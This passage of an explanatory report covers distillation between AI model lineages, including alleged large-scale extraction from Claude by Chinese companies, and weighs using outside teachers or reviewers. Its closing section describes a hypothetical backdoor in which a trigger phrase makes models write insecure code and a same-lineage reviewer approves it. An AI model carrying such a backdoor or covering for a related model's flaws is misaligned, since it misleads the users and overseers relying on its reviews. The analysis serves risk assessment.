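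### Text that crosses between lineages

Models also learn directly from models in other lineages, usually through text. AsiaOne gives several examples from the Reuters review of Chinese documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

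Unauthorized distillation appears to happen on a far larger scale. In September 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic published its own figures the same month, and *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists them by company. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

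| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

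These are one company's allegations about its competitors. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. If the claims on both sides are true, developers in each country have trained models on text from the other country's models.

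Sources disagree about how much the student models gained. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American policy group SCSP, supports restricting distillation but warns that a narrowing gap in test scores doesn't prove distillation is the cause.

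Alibaba's case matters most for the spread of traits. According to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the 151 million exchanges to train Qwen models, and Qwen has more derivatives than any other model family. If the allegation is right, a trait that shows in Claude's text could pass into a Qwen base model through distillation, and then into thousands of derivatives through shared weights. Separate lineages would not stop this, because distillation uses only text. No published experiment has traced a harmful trait along such a path.

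Distillation may also transfer some traits without others. Anthropic warned in February that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a developer collects only useful answers about programming, the training data will contain few refusals. The student can then learn to program without learning to refuse dangerous requests, even though the teacher did both.

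Providers can make large-scale distillation harder. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. But developers can still use text already in circulation, and web pages containing model-written text may enter the training data of every later model.

### A teacher or reviewer from another lineage

If hidden traits pass most easily within a lineage, a developer could choose a teacher from outside the student's lineage. Tang and colleagues' results with small models suggest that this would help if the student trained on number lists, but not much if it learned from the teacher's probabilities.

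Using an outside teacher also has drawbacks. Its tokenizer may differ from the student's, which makes its probabilities harder to use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, so some of the strongest teachers may be unavailable. The outside teacher can also have faults of its own, and these may be harder to investigate than faults in the developers' own models because developers often know little about another company's data.

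A model from another lineage has a clearer advantage as a reviewer, because the student doesn't train on its output. If a trigger phrase makes a company's models write insecure code, a reviewer from the same lineage may have the same backdoor and approve the code. An unrelated reviewer is unlikely to have that backdoor, although it could still miss the flaw.

For ordinary mistakes the benefit is smaller. If a model and its reviewer each fail on a share $p$ of tasks, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, both fail on a share

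$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each model fails on 10% of tasks ($p$ = 0.1) and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail on 1% of tasks, so the reviewer catches 90% of the other model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 5.5% of tasks, and the reviewer catches only 45%. Choosing a reviewer from another company should lower the correlation somewhat, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that much of it would remain, particularly between two very capable models.

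A weaker reviewer might make more independent mistakes, but it would also reject more good work. The company has to pay to run the second model and to have people settle disagreements. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and graded model on questions with known answers. This can show whether two models from different companies fail on the same tasks, which you can't tell from their names and recorded ancestry. It won't reveal a backdoor unless a question happens to trigger it. A developer worried about inherited faults therefore still has a reason to choose an unrelated reviewer, even if it and the graded model make similar mistakes on ordinary questions.
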